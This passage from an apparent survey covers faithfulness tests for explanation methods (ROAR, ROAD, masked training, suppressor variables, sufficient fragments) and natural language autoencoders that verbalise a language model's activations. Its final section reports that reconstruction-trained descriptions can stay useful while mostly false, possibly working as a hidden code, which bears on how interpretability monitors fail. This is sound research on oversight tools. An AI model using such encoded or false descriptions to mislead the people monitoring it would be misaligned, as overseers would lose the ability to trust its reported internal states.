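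The study needed 540 altered image datasets and five training runs for each combination of method and deletion level. ROAR also gives one score for a whole method, so researchers can't use it to check the explanation of a single prediction.

A deeper problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one whose explanations are under test. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their general framework for comparing faithfulness tests because it alters the network. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. That is plausible, but the result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose the film network relies on the studio's name, and words such as "superb" predict the label equally well. An explanation that marks the studio's name is faithful.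 But if the name is deleted from every review, the new network will learn from "superb" instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR will give the faithful explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs have this effect, and they test several levels of deletion to try to find the point where the last copy of the information disappears.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues wanted to test single explanations using the network under study itself, so they trained it on cut-up texts from the start. Each training batch contains every text twice under the same label, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words left. This teaches the network to make sensible predictions from fragments. Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with randomly removed words improved by up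 to 22.9 points.

They also compared five ways of removing a word: cutting it out and closing the gap, replacing its internal representation with zeros, putting a mask token in its place, blocking the network's attention to it, and averaging the predictions over words that are likely in that position according to another language model. In networks with ordinary training, the mask token and blocked attention disturbed predictions least. On one dataset of short film-review sentences, zeros lowered accuracy by up to ten points more than the mask token did. The averaging method was regularly more than ten points worse than the best alternative, even though it fills the gap with plausible words. After training on masked inputs, the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

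Scores for the explanations fell as well. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched for good explanations by trying many random sets of words and keeping the set with the best score. This gave a comprehensiveness of 0.56 on ordinary networks and 0.32 on networks trained with masked inputs. They take the difference as a sign that unfamiliar inputs make the score easier to raise, because a search is more likely to find a fragment that pushes the network's confidence to an extreme. Training on fragments may also have taught the network to draw on many words at once, so that it depends less on any few of them. If so, the lower score accurately reflects a change in how the network uses words.

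For the same reason, the method suits a developer who is about to train a network and wants explanations later, but it is of little use to an auditor who has to examine a network already in service. It also cannot guarantee that random starting values no longer affect the score, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could probably still build a network that recognises the words an explanation method picks, because those words are chosen by some regular principle, while the training fragments are random.

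### What the shape of a mask reveals

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much a retrained network can learn from the positions of the gaps, the weakness of ROAR mentioned in the previous section. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good explanation marks the object, but the position of the painted-over patch still reveals the answer. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score.

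They separated this effect from the rest with the mutual information that the first section introduced. Let C be the class, M the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second to the extent that the mask cannot be recovered from the altered image. If the test paints all removed pixels one fixed colour, the mask can be recovered exactly, so the third term is zero and the score includes all the information in the mask's shape.

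To find out how much information that is, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixels from the images. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From the masks of one method, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that received full images. The class information in the masks may also partly explain why several methods did worse than random marks under ROAR, since randomly scattered gaps contain no such information.

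Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gaps less conspicuously. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their regularity.

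The effect shows when the same methods are tested in two orders. If an explanation is good, accuracy should drop fast when the most important pixels are removed first, and slowly when the least important are removed first. A sound test should therefore rank the methods similarly in both orders. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders over eight explanation methods was −0.01, which means almost no agreement. With ROAD's filling, it was 0.61. Leakage explains this pattern well because it keeps accuracy high in both orders, which lowers a method's rank when the most important pixels are removed first and raises it when they are removed last. The SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, whose masks leaked so much, ranked worst of four related methods in the first case and best in the second. With ROAD's filling, it ranked best in both.

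Less conspicuous filling also makes retraining almost unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 for a fixed colour and 0.84 for the new filling. Rong and colleagues therefore leave retraining out of ROAD, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, the test also uses the original network, so the objection about explaining one network and testing another no longer applies.

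Agreement between two versions of a test is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth, because the two versions can share biases, and ROAR and ROAD seem to share at least one.

### A bias towards smooth explanations

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) compares two kinds of worthless explanation on photographs of 200 bird species. One marks pixels scattered at random, and the other marks a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses the network. When ROAR removed half of each image, the retrained network was 71.0% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% accurate if they formed a rectangle. Scattered gaps leave the bird recognisable, while a rectangle can cover it completely. ROAR treats lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so it rates the rectangle far above the scattered pixels.

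If ROAR favours compact marks, blurring an importance map should improve its score. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the network. Yet a standard Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. These counts record only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. Earlier, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a hint of the same bias. Its method scored slightly worse than two others under ROAR, and smoothing its maps removed the difference.

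Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which the score improves while the explanations lose all information about the network. A label copies the first of two coins. The explanation names the first coin for half of all networks and the second coin for the other half. If the test removes whichever coin the explanation names, the label remains readable half the time. If every explanation instead names the first coin, the label is never readable and the ROAR score is perfect, but the explanations contain no information about the networks because they are all the same.

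Some of the improvement in score from blurring may be deserved. Blurring cannot add information, but it can make existing information easier to use. A raw importance map is often speckled with noise, and the average over a neighbourhood may locate the region the network relied on better than any single pixel does. This argument doesn't apply to the random rectangle, which contains no information about the network.

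### Which removal method to use

Advice now depends on the type of input and whether the network can still be trained. For images, ROAD avoids both retraining and most of the leakage. Song and colleagues advise against ranking explanation methods by ROAD or ROAR scores alone, though they don't reject either test. They recommend also reporting how smooth each method's maps are. For text, Hase and colleagues recommend training on masked inputs where possible, and otherwise using a mask token or blocking attention.

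The most recent proposal is to build masking into a language model's training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the developer Guide Labs that learned language by restoring hidden words. A mask token is therefore an ordinary part of its input. To measure a word's importance, they replace it with the mask token and record the change in the output. They hold that an explanation can be faithful only if the model's training covered the altered inputs. The paper is a developer's case for its own design and does not compare removal methods, and the proposal does not change existing models. Researchers still use comprehensiveness and sufficiency on models without such training. For example, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation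 Framework*, use a version that counts changed predictions instead of changes in confidence, and they include random marks for comparison.

How much the choice matters for the ranking of explanation methods varies widely between the published results. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rong and colleagues, a change of filling alone reordered the four versions of integrated gradients. With the most important pixels removed first, the order from best to worst was:

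- fixed colour: plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad
- neighbour average: SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad

Four of the six pairs change order. The text results of Hase and colleagues are much more stable. They give both scores for LIME, integrated gradients and Anchors on five datasets, which allows 30 pairs to be compared between ordinary networks and networks trained on masked inputs. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always yields the same prediction. Only three of the 30 pairs change order, even though the scores often change a great deal. LIME was usually well ahead of the other two methods, and a lead that large can remain even when the test is flawed. The four versions of integrated gradients are very similar, and the choice of filling determined which of them looked best.

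## Inputs that help the network but explain little to a person

A test can correctly identify an input that a network uses and still give a high score to an explanation that misleads its reader. In the cases below, the network does respond to the input that the explanation marks, and nobody has hidden a code in the explanation or tampered with the network. Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation should mark such an input.

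### An input that only cancels noise

The first section mentioned reviewers who praise every film. Let y be +1 if a reviewer liked the film and −1 if not, with both equally common. One input, x1, measures how warm the wording of the review is. The other, x2, measures how warm this reviewer's wording usually is. The reviewer's habit, n, affects both:

x1 = y + n

x2 = n

Suppose n follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and generous reviewers like as many films as harsh ones do, so n is independent of y. A network that computes x1 − x2 gets y + n − n = y, so it is always right. The input x2 is a suppressor variable because it helps the network predict y but contains no information about y on its own.

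If x2 is set to zero, the network computes y + n and takes the sign as its verdict. If the reviewer liked the film, the verdict is correct when 1 + n is above zero, so n must be above −1. That is half a standard deviation below the mean, and a normal variable exceeds it with probability 0.69. The same holds for films the reviewer disliked, so accuracy falls from 100% to about 69%. If the network receives only x2, it computes −n, whose sign is unrelated to y, and accuracy is 50%.

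Because the network is always right on whole inputs, these accuracies also give the share of cases in which it repeats its original verdict. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, counted here in percentage points of repeated verdicts, come out as follows (with nothing left to go on, the network guesses):

| What the explanation marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 50 | −31 |
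| x2 | 31 | −50 |
| Both | 50 | 0 |
| An input that the network ignores | 0 | −50 |

When x2 is the only input marked, it scores 31 points on comprehensiveness, which tests the effect of removing it. On sufficiency, which tests the effect of keeping only x2, it scores the same as an input that the network ignores. But sufficiency can also reward marking a suppressor, because adding x2 to an explanation that already marks x1 raises the score by 31 points.

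The averages also don't show what happens in single cases. For example, if a harsh reviewer with n = −3 liked the film, then x1 is −2, x2 is −3 and the network outputs 1, "positive". Removing x2 changes the output to −2, "negative", while keeping only x2 raises it to 3, which is "positive" by a wider margin. Both tests therefore favour marking x2 for this review.

Retraining would not change the result, since a new network that learned from x1 alone could do no better than 69%, so the previous section's objection about unfamiliar inputs doesn't apply. Accuracy falls because x2 carries information about y once x1 is known. A warmth of 0.5 could come from a slightly harsh reviewer who liked the film (n = −0.5) or from a generous one who didn't (n = 1.5), and x2 distinguishes the two cases.

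In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to question what it means for a network to "use" an input. The output x1 − x2 equals y, so it is statistically independent of x2. If a reviewer became more generous, x1 and x2 would rise together and the verdict would stay the same. A deletion test changes x2 but holds x1 fixed, a combination that the process behind the data would not produce.

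### Which methods mark suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular explanation methods do in a more general version of the example. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best possible linear classifier then weights x1 and x2 in the ratio

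1 : −c × s1/s2

Any correlation gives the suppressor some weight, which can exceed the weight on the informative input. Suppose x2 records the reviewer's habit at a third of its strength. The network must then compute x1 − 3 × x2, and a method that measures importance by the weights will rate x2 three times as important as x1.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs, all give the suppressor x2 some importance. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would change the network's classification, include a change to x2. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the examples and measures how much the network's performance drops. It also marks x2, as does pixel flipping, a deletion test of the kind described in the first section. A deletion test therefore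 can't reveal that an explanation method marks suppressors, because marking them improves the method's score.

A few methods give x2 exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the network's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the review example the output is y, so x1 gets Cov(y + n, y) = 1 and x2 gets Cov(n, y) = 0. Another, FIRM, averages the output over all examples that share a value of the input and measures how much this average varies from one value to another. For x2, the average doesn't vary. Both methods use the network and the correlations in the training data, while most of the methods that mark x2 treat the inputs as if each could change alone.

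These results concern two inputs and a linear classifier. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, studied the same question using artificial 8 × 8 pixel images. The label affected pixels in the upper-left and lower-left corners, while noise unrelated to the label affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. A classifier could therefore measure the noise in the upper right and subtract it from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

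The score for an explanation method was the probability that it gave a pixel related to the label more importance than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 1, and SHAP fell in between. Permutation importance gave the lower-left corner, which contained only signal, much less importance than the upper-right corner, which contained only noise.

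This benchmark can't show whether LIME was wrong. The classifiers did put weight on the noisy corner, so LIME described them accurately, but the benchmark counts a pixel as correct only if it is related to the label. Wilming and colleagues point out that in this setting the covariance between each pixel and the label, which can be computed without a classifier, would earn the best possible score. The benchmark therefore rewards a good description of the data. The two extensions of Pattern also produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map for the whole dataset, which is a weakness in methods meant to explain individual decisions.

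As a compromise, Wilming and colleagues suggest marking only inputs that an ordinary explanation method selects and that are also statistically related to the label. In the review example, this would leave x1.

### Filtering suppressors out of a complex network's explanations

A covariance over the whole dataset is of little use when different inputs matter in different cases. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore apply the idea behind Pattern close to one input at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from the simple linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around the input. It then takes training examples near that input and measures how each part of them varies with the output of the simple model. With w for the weights of the simple model, x for a nearby example and λ for a constant that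 keeps the estimate stable, the importance of part j is

a_j = Cov(x_j, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

The formula uses the simple model's output instead of the true label, so the result still depends on the network.

In a small demonstration, the label is the sign of s1 × s2, where s1 and s2 are independent random numbers. The network receives s1 + d, s2 − d and the noise d. LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave d substantial importance, but PatternLocal gave it almost none.

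Results from larger tests were less clear. On artificial images of block shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods in the harder tasks. When the experimenters made the background noise more correlated, which creates suppressor pixels, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable. This is good evidence that PatternLocal does what it was designed to do. But when the shapes could move and turn and the noise was correlated, two simple edge detectors did as well or better, even though they don't use the network.

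On brain scans with artificial lesions, the comparison depends on how much of each map counts. The error below is the distance that the importance would have to travel to match the true lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance:

| Method | Error, whole map | Error, only importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
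| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 |

PatternLocal is best only after the cut-off. Even then, 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably argue that people look mainly at the strongest marks, but PatternLocal's lead depends on the cut-off. They also tuned the settings of PatternLocal and several rival methods against the known correct answer, which a user with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs training examples that are similar to the input and line up with it, so it suits medical scans but not holiday photographs.

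### Fragments that are enough for the network

An input can also be enough for a network to reach its answer but mean nothing to a person. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They removed words with low estimated importance one at a time for as long as the network's answer stayed the same, and they tried several orders of removal to find the shortest remaining input.

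Given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", one network answered correctly with confidence 0.78. With every word of the question except "did" deleted, it gave the same answer with confidence 0.91. An explanation that marks only "did" thus has a sufficiency of 0.91 − 0.78 = 0.13, while one that marks the whole question would score 0.

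The other two tasks were to answer questions about a picture and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The deletions affected only the question or the second sentence. On average 2.3 words remained in questions about paragraphs, 2.3 in questions about pictures and 1.5 in the sentence task. Feng and colleagues then gave 200 examples per task to people recruited online. One group received the originals and another the shortened versions:

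| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The first row gives a score for overlap with the correct answer, and the other rows give percentages. The network's answers were the same in both columns by design. People who had to choose between a shortened example and one with random words removed picked each about half the time, except in questions about pictures, where they modestly preferred the shortened example (61.6%).

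Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did something similar with images. They masked pixels step by step, each time choosing those whose loss least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5% of a small CIFAR-10 photograph remained. Their main results for one type of network, a 20-layer design called ResNet20, were:

| Network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
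|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 images using only the selected 5% of pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see full images. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. On ImageNet photographs, a network needed 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they included the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

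Both experiments used network designs that were common at the time, and their percentages describe those networks, not current language and vision models. Training also affects the result. When Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to be unsure about the shortened texts, the average remainder of a paragraph question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on such remainders rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall.

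### Why the fragments work

The two groups explain their findings differently. Feng and colleagues attribute theirs to overconfidence, because nothing in ordinary training teaches a network to lower its confidence when a question makes no sense. In their example of where this begins, a network is asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" about a paragraph that describes two football teams. "Broncos" has the lowest estimated importance of any word in the question, and removing it hardly changes the network's answer or confidence, though a person could no longer tell which team the question is about. Feng and colleagues hold that the network is at fault when an explanation leaves "Broncos" unmarked and so looks bad, because the network really does make little use of the word.

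Carter and colleagues think that the selected pixels contain real patterns that help predict the label, although people can't recognise them. Their evidence, in the fourth row of the table, is that a new network trained only on selected pixels was as accurate on new images as one trained on full photographs.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the positions of the selected pixels could encode a prediction, as in the second section. A network that saw the whole image chose the pixels using its own predicted label, in both the training and test images. Carter and colleagues used the predicted label to avoid leaking the true one, but the prediction can still leak. The accuracy of 92.5% matches the original network's, as it would if the positions encoded the prediction perfectly. The pixels in the last row were chosen at random, so their positions can't encode a prediction. That row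 shows that 5% of the pixels can carry a good deal of information, though far less than the fourth row suggests.

The second row doesn't depend on this argument. The original network, which had never learned any code, gave confident answers for the fragments. It may have done so because they contain patterns it learned or because a search through unfamiliar inputs can find some that produce such answers. A second network of the same design, trained separately, correctly classified only 25.8% of the subsets selected with the first, which suggests that many fragments suit the peculiarities of one network. The shortened texts carried over better. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentences to a network of another design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

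Even if a fragment of the input is enough for the network to reach the same prediction, the network may not have relied on it when it had the whole input. A photograph can contain several separate fragments that would each be enough, and a high sufficiency score for one of them doesn't measure what the others contributed.

### Explaining the network or explaining the world

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors hold that an explanation should mark an input as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target, the thing the network was trained to predict. They call this the statistical association property and regard it as a minimum requirement for most purposes, because people who are told that an input was important usually conclude that it is related to the target. Their medical example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises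 with age, so a good network uses age to subtract the age-related part. A doctor who sees age marked as important may wrongly infer that age is a risk factor or, knowing that it isn't, that the network is faulty.

The opposing view is that an explanation must show what the network does, however odd. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should show meaningless pixels. A method biased toward sensible-looking marks would falsely reassure users about how the network works. On this view, strange explanations are often the most valuable. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to detect rulers, which dermatologists tend to place beside moles they already suspect. Anyone deciding whether to use the classifier needs an explanation that marks the ruler, even though it teaches them nothing about cancer.

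The ruler example also shows that the first view doesn't require explanations to be plausible. Rulers were statistically related to the diagnosis in those photographs, so a method can mark them and still satisfy the association property. A method could also mark the meaningless pixels, if they do carry information about the label. The property rules out only inputs that have no relation to the target, such as age in the blood-pressure example.

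The association property sometimes rules out too much. Suppose a label records whether two coins landed the same way up. The coins together determine the label, but each coin alone is independent of it, so the property rules out marking either. The control-flow inputs from the second section can have the same problem. Puli and colleagues would fault an explanation that conceals coin c in their three-coin example, but the association property rules out marking c because c alone is independent of the label.

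The demonstration of PatternLocal has this feature too. The sign of s1 × s2 is independent of each of the three inputs on its own, yet Gjølbye and colleagues count two of them as important and only the noise as a false positive. This classification is sensible, but it needs a broader criterion than association between one input and the target. Wilming and co-authors acknowledge in both papers that complex, non-linear tasks need definitions of importance that don't yet exist. For now, the requirement is convincing where inputs contribute separately, but it is unreliable where they matter only in combination.

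### Which uses favour which answer

Someone who maintains the film network needs to know that it depends on x2. If the source of that input failed and delivered another reviewer's habit, the network would compute y plus the difference between two unrelated habits, and its accuracy would drop to about 64%, lower than if x2 were set to zero. An explanation that left out x2 because it is unrelated to y would hide this dependence. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every input a network uses, for instance to remove the rest. Carter and colleagues found that strange fragments can also be useful for diagnosis. The smallest fragment sufficient for the network's classification was consistently smaller for images that it misclassified, so its size gave some warning of an error.

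Knowing that a network uses an input may not be enough to correct the network. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring network that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The network may use sex as evidence about future performance. Or it may use sex to correct another input, such as a test score, that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to performance. In the second case, a regulator who ordered sex removed would make the decisions depend on sex through the test score, just as removing x2 leaves the reviewer's habit in the film verdict. Sex gets a good score on a deletion test in both cases. To tell them apart, the regulator needs to know how sex, the test score and performance are related in the data.

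The case for the association property is stronger in scientific discovery, because the researcher wants to learn about the disease or the brain and uses the network only as a tool. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a network that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A deletion test supports marking both inputs, but a researcher who followed up the noise probe would waste her time. However, one discovery Haufe and colleagues hope for is a disease that depends on an interaction of several unknown genes. If each gene matters only in the presence of another, each may show no association with the disease on its own, and a strict filter would discard the finding.

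Neither view is sufficient for advice to a patient. A symptom is related to the disease, and a network that diagnoses the disease may rely on it heavily, so both sides would mark it. Treating the symptom would change the network's output but not the disease. The same goes for a bank customer who asks how to get a loan. She can learn from an accurate account of the network what would change the bank's decision, but not what would make her more likely to repay, because that takes knowledge of causes. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommendations of this kind in general require complete knowledge of the causal relations behind the data, which observations alone can't supply.

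## Descriptions of a language model's activations

Marks on an input can't express everything that a developer may want to know about a network. By the last word of the film review from the first section, a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes the text, may encode that the text is a review, that complaint has turned into praise, or that the whole exchange looks like a test. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic presented a method that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The method trains and scores these descriptions with an information-usefulness test, in which a second network has to rebuild the activation from the words alone.

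### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the system from two networks, both adapted from the language model under study, the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads the description, without the activation or the original text, and outputs a list of numbers of the same length. Write h for an activation, z for the verbaliser's description of it and R(z) for the reconstructor's output. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

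L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

The reported score, the fraction of variance explained, compares this loss with the error of a system that always outputs the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions bring it down to 0.15, FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Both networks learn from the same loss. Training moves the reconstructor's output towards the correct numbers. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a low reconstruction error.

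Neither formula includes a term for whether the description is true. If a verbaliser writes "restaurant" whenever the text is about a film and "film" whenever it is about a restaurant, a reconstructor that has learned the swap will rebuild the activations just as well as it would from correct descriptions. The same holds for any one-to-one rewriting s of the descriptions. If the verbaliser writes s(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor first undoes the rewriting, its output is still R(z) and the loss is the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require readable text, or any connection in meaning between the text and the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, nevertheless counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

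### The first training stage

In practice, the descriptions are readable because of an earlier training stage. Without it, the verbaliser has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word, and it writes nonsense. In some early experiments that skipped this stage, the text became gibberish even as FVE rose.

In the first stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token (a word or part of a word). They then give the text, but not the activation, to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it to name the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon", Claude's answer included the unfinished name of the dynasty and the formal style of a chronicle. The verbaliser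 learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. They call this a "text-summarization proxy task". Training on it typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the first stage.

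The method therefore relies on two proxies. The first is Claude's guess about which information would be useful to a language model, which stands in for the information the target model uses. Claude never receives the activation, so its answer can describe the text sensibly and still be wrong about the target model. The second, used later, is a description's usefulness to the reconstructor, which stands in for the description's accuracy. The verbaliser starts with the kinds of claims found in Claude's guesses, and reconstruction determines which of them it keeps making. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt steers Claude's answers and brings unknown biases into the descriptions.

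### Starting from false guesses

Researchers in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how much the result depends on Claude's guesses. They applied Anthropic's published code to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. Claude gave its best guesses in the normal run, and in another run it had to turn each feature into related nonsense. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote, for example, that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

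The researchers then had a newer Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 unseen texts into claims and rate each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The ratings measure plausibility, which for activation descriptions means whether their claims about the input text are true.

| Claude's guesses | FVE after first stage | Final FVE | Claims judged true after first stage | Claims judged true at the end |
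|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended only 0.02 apart in FVE, but the share of true claims was about eleven times as high in the normal one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes this as a sign that training for reconstruction doesn't select against false claims. The first row is at least as strong evidence against using FVE as a proxy. In the normal run, reconstruction training raised FVE from 0.61 to 0.70 while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds, so a developer choosing between the two versions by FVE would have kept the less truthful one.

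Reconstruction training did remove some additions. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with the Roman senator Cato's call to destroy Carthage. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence in the first stage, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the second stage's 780 steps. In a different run, Claude wrote guesses that expressed a love of Carthage, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but without affection.

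The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence repeated in every description uses up tokens without giving the reconstructor any information about the activation. The metaphors vary with the text, but plain words convey the same information in fewer tokens. Reconstruction training therefore removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it may keep false claims, since these can help.

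### How false claims can help to rebuild an activation

The first of the MATS researchers' two hypotheses is that a few true fragments are enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the final paragraph of each description deals with that word. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. When the researchers trained a system on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps.

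Under the second hypothesis, the false claims vary regularly with the text. If the verbaliser mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection. This would be a kind of code made of whole claims. The researchers compare it to subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on number sequences that another model wrote picks up that model's preference for an animal.

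Both hypotheses may be true, although the run with last paragraphs supports the first more directly. If the last word accounts for most of the score, a developer could learn more by scoring the rest of the description separately. But if false claims act as a code, that separate score would be misleading too.

The experiment was limited to one small model and a fifth of the training documents in Anthropic's run on the same model, which reached an FVE of 0.75. A language model judged the claims, and it may have given ratings near zero to claims that quote the last word correctly but get everything else wrong, so the 0.7% figure may leave out some true fragments. The ratings also compare claims with the text, not with the model's computation. If the target model misread a text, a false claim about the text could accurately describe the model's state. Misreadings can hardly account for 99% of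 the claims, but they are a reason not to equate plausibility with faithfulness.

Descriptions of activations in a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, were more often true. According to the MATS researchers' summary of Anthropic's figures, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Yet the FVE was 0.61, lower than in either of the two small systems. The judges and texts differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the steep fall in the share of true claims in the small model may not be typical.

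### Anthropic's evidence for the method

Besides measuring FVE, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. For three Claude models, performance on these tests improved as FVE rose during training. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the system for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. FVE predicted performance less well across different target models. The Opus 4.6 system had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests, although the models differ in too many ways to draw a firm conclusion.

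These gains could occur even if the rate of false claims stayed constant. A description may gain one relevant fact while most of its details are still made up. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and distrust single claims. They also found that claims are more often true when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got more direct evidence about truth by removing single claims from descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error increased. On average, the error increased more when they removed true claims than when they removed false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text increased the error more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

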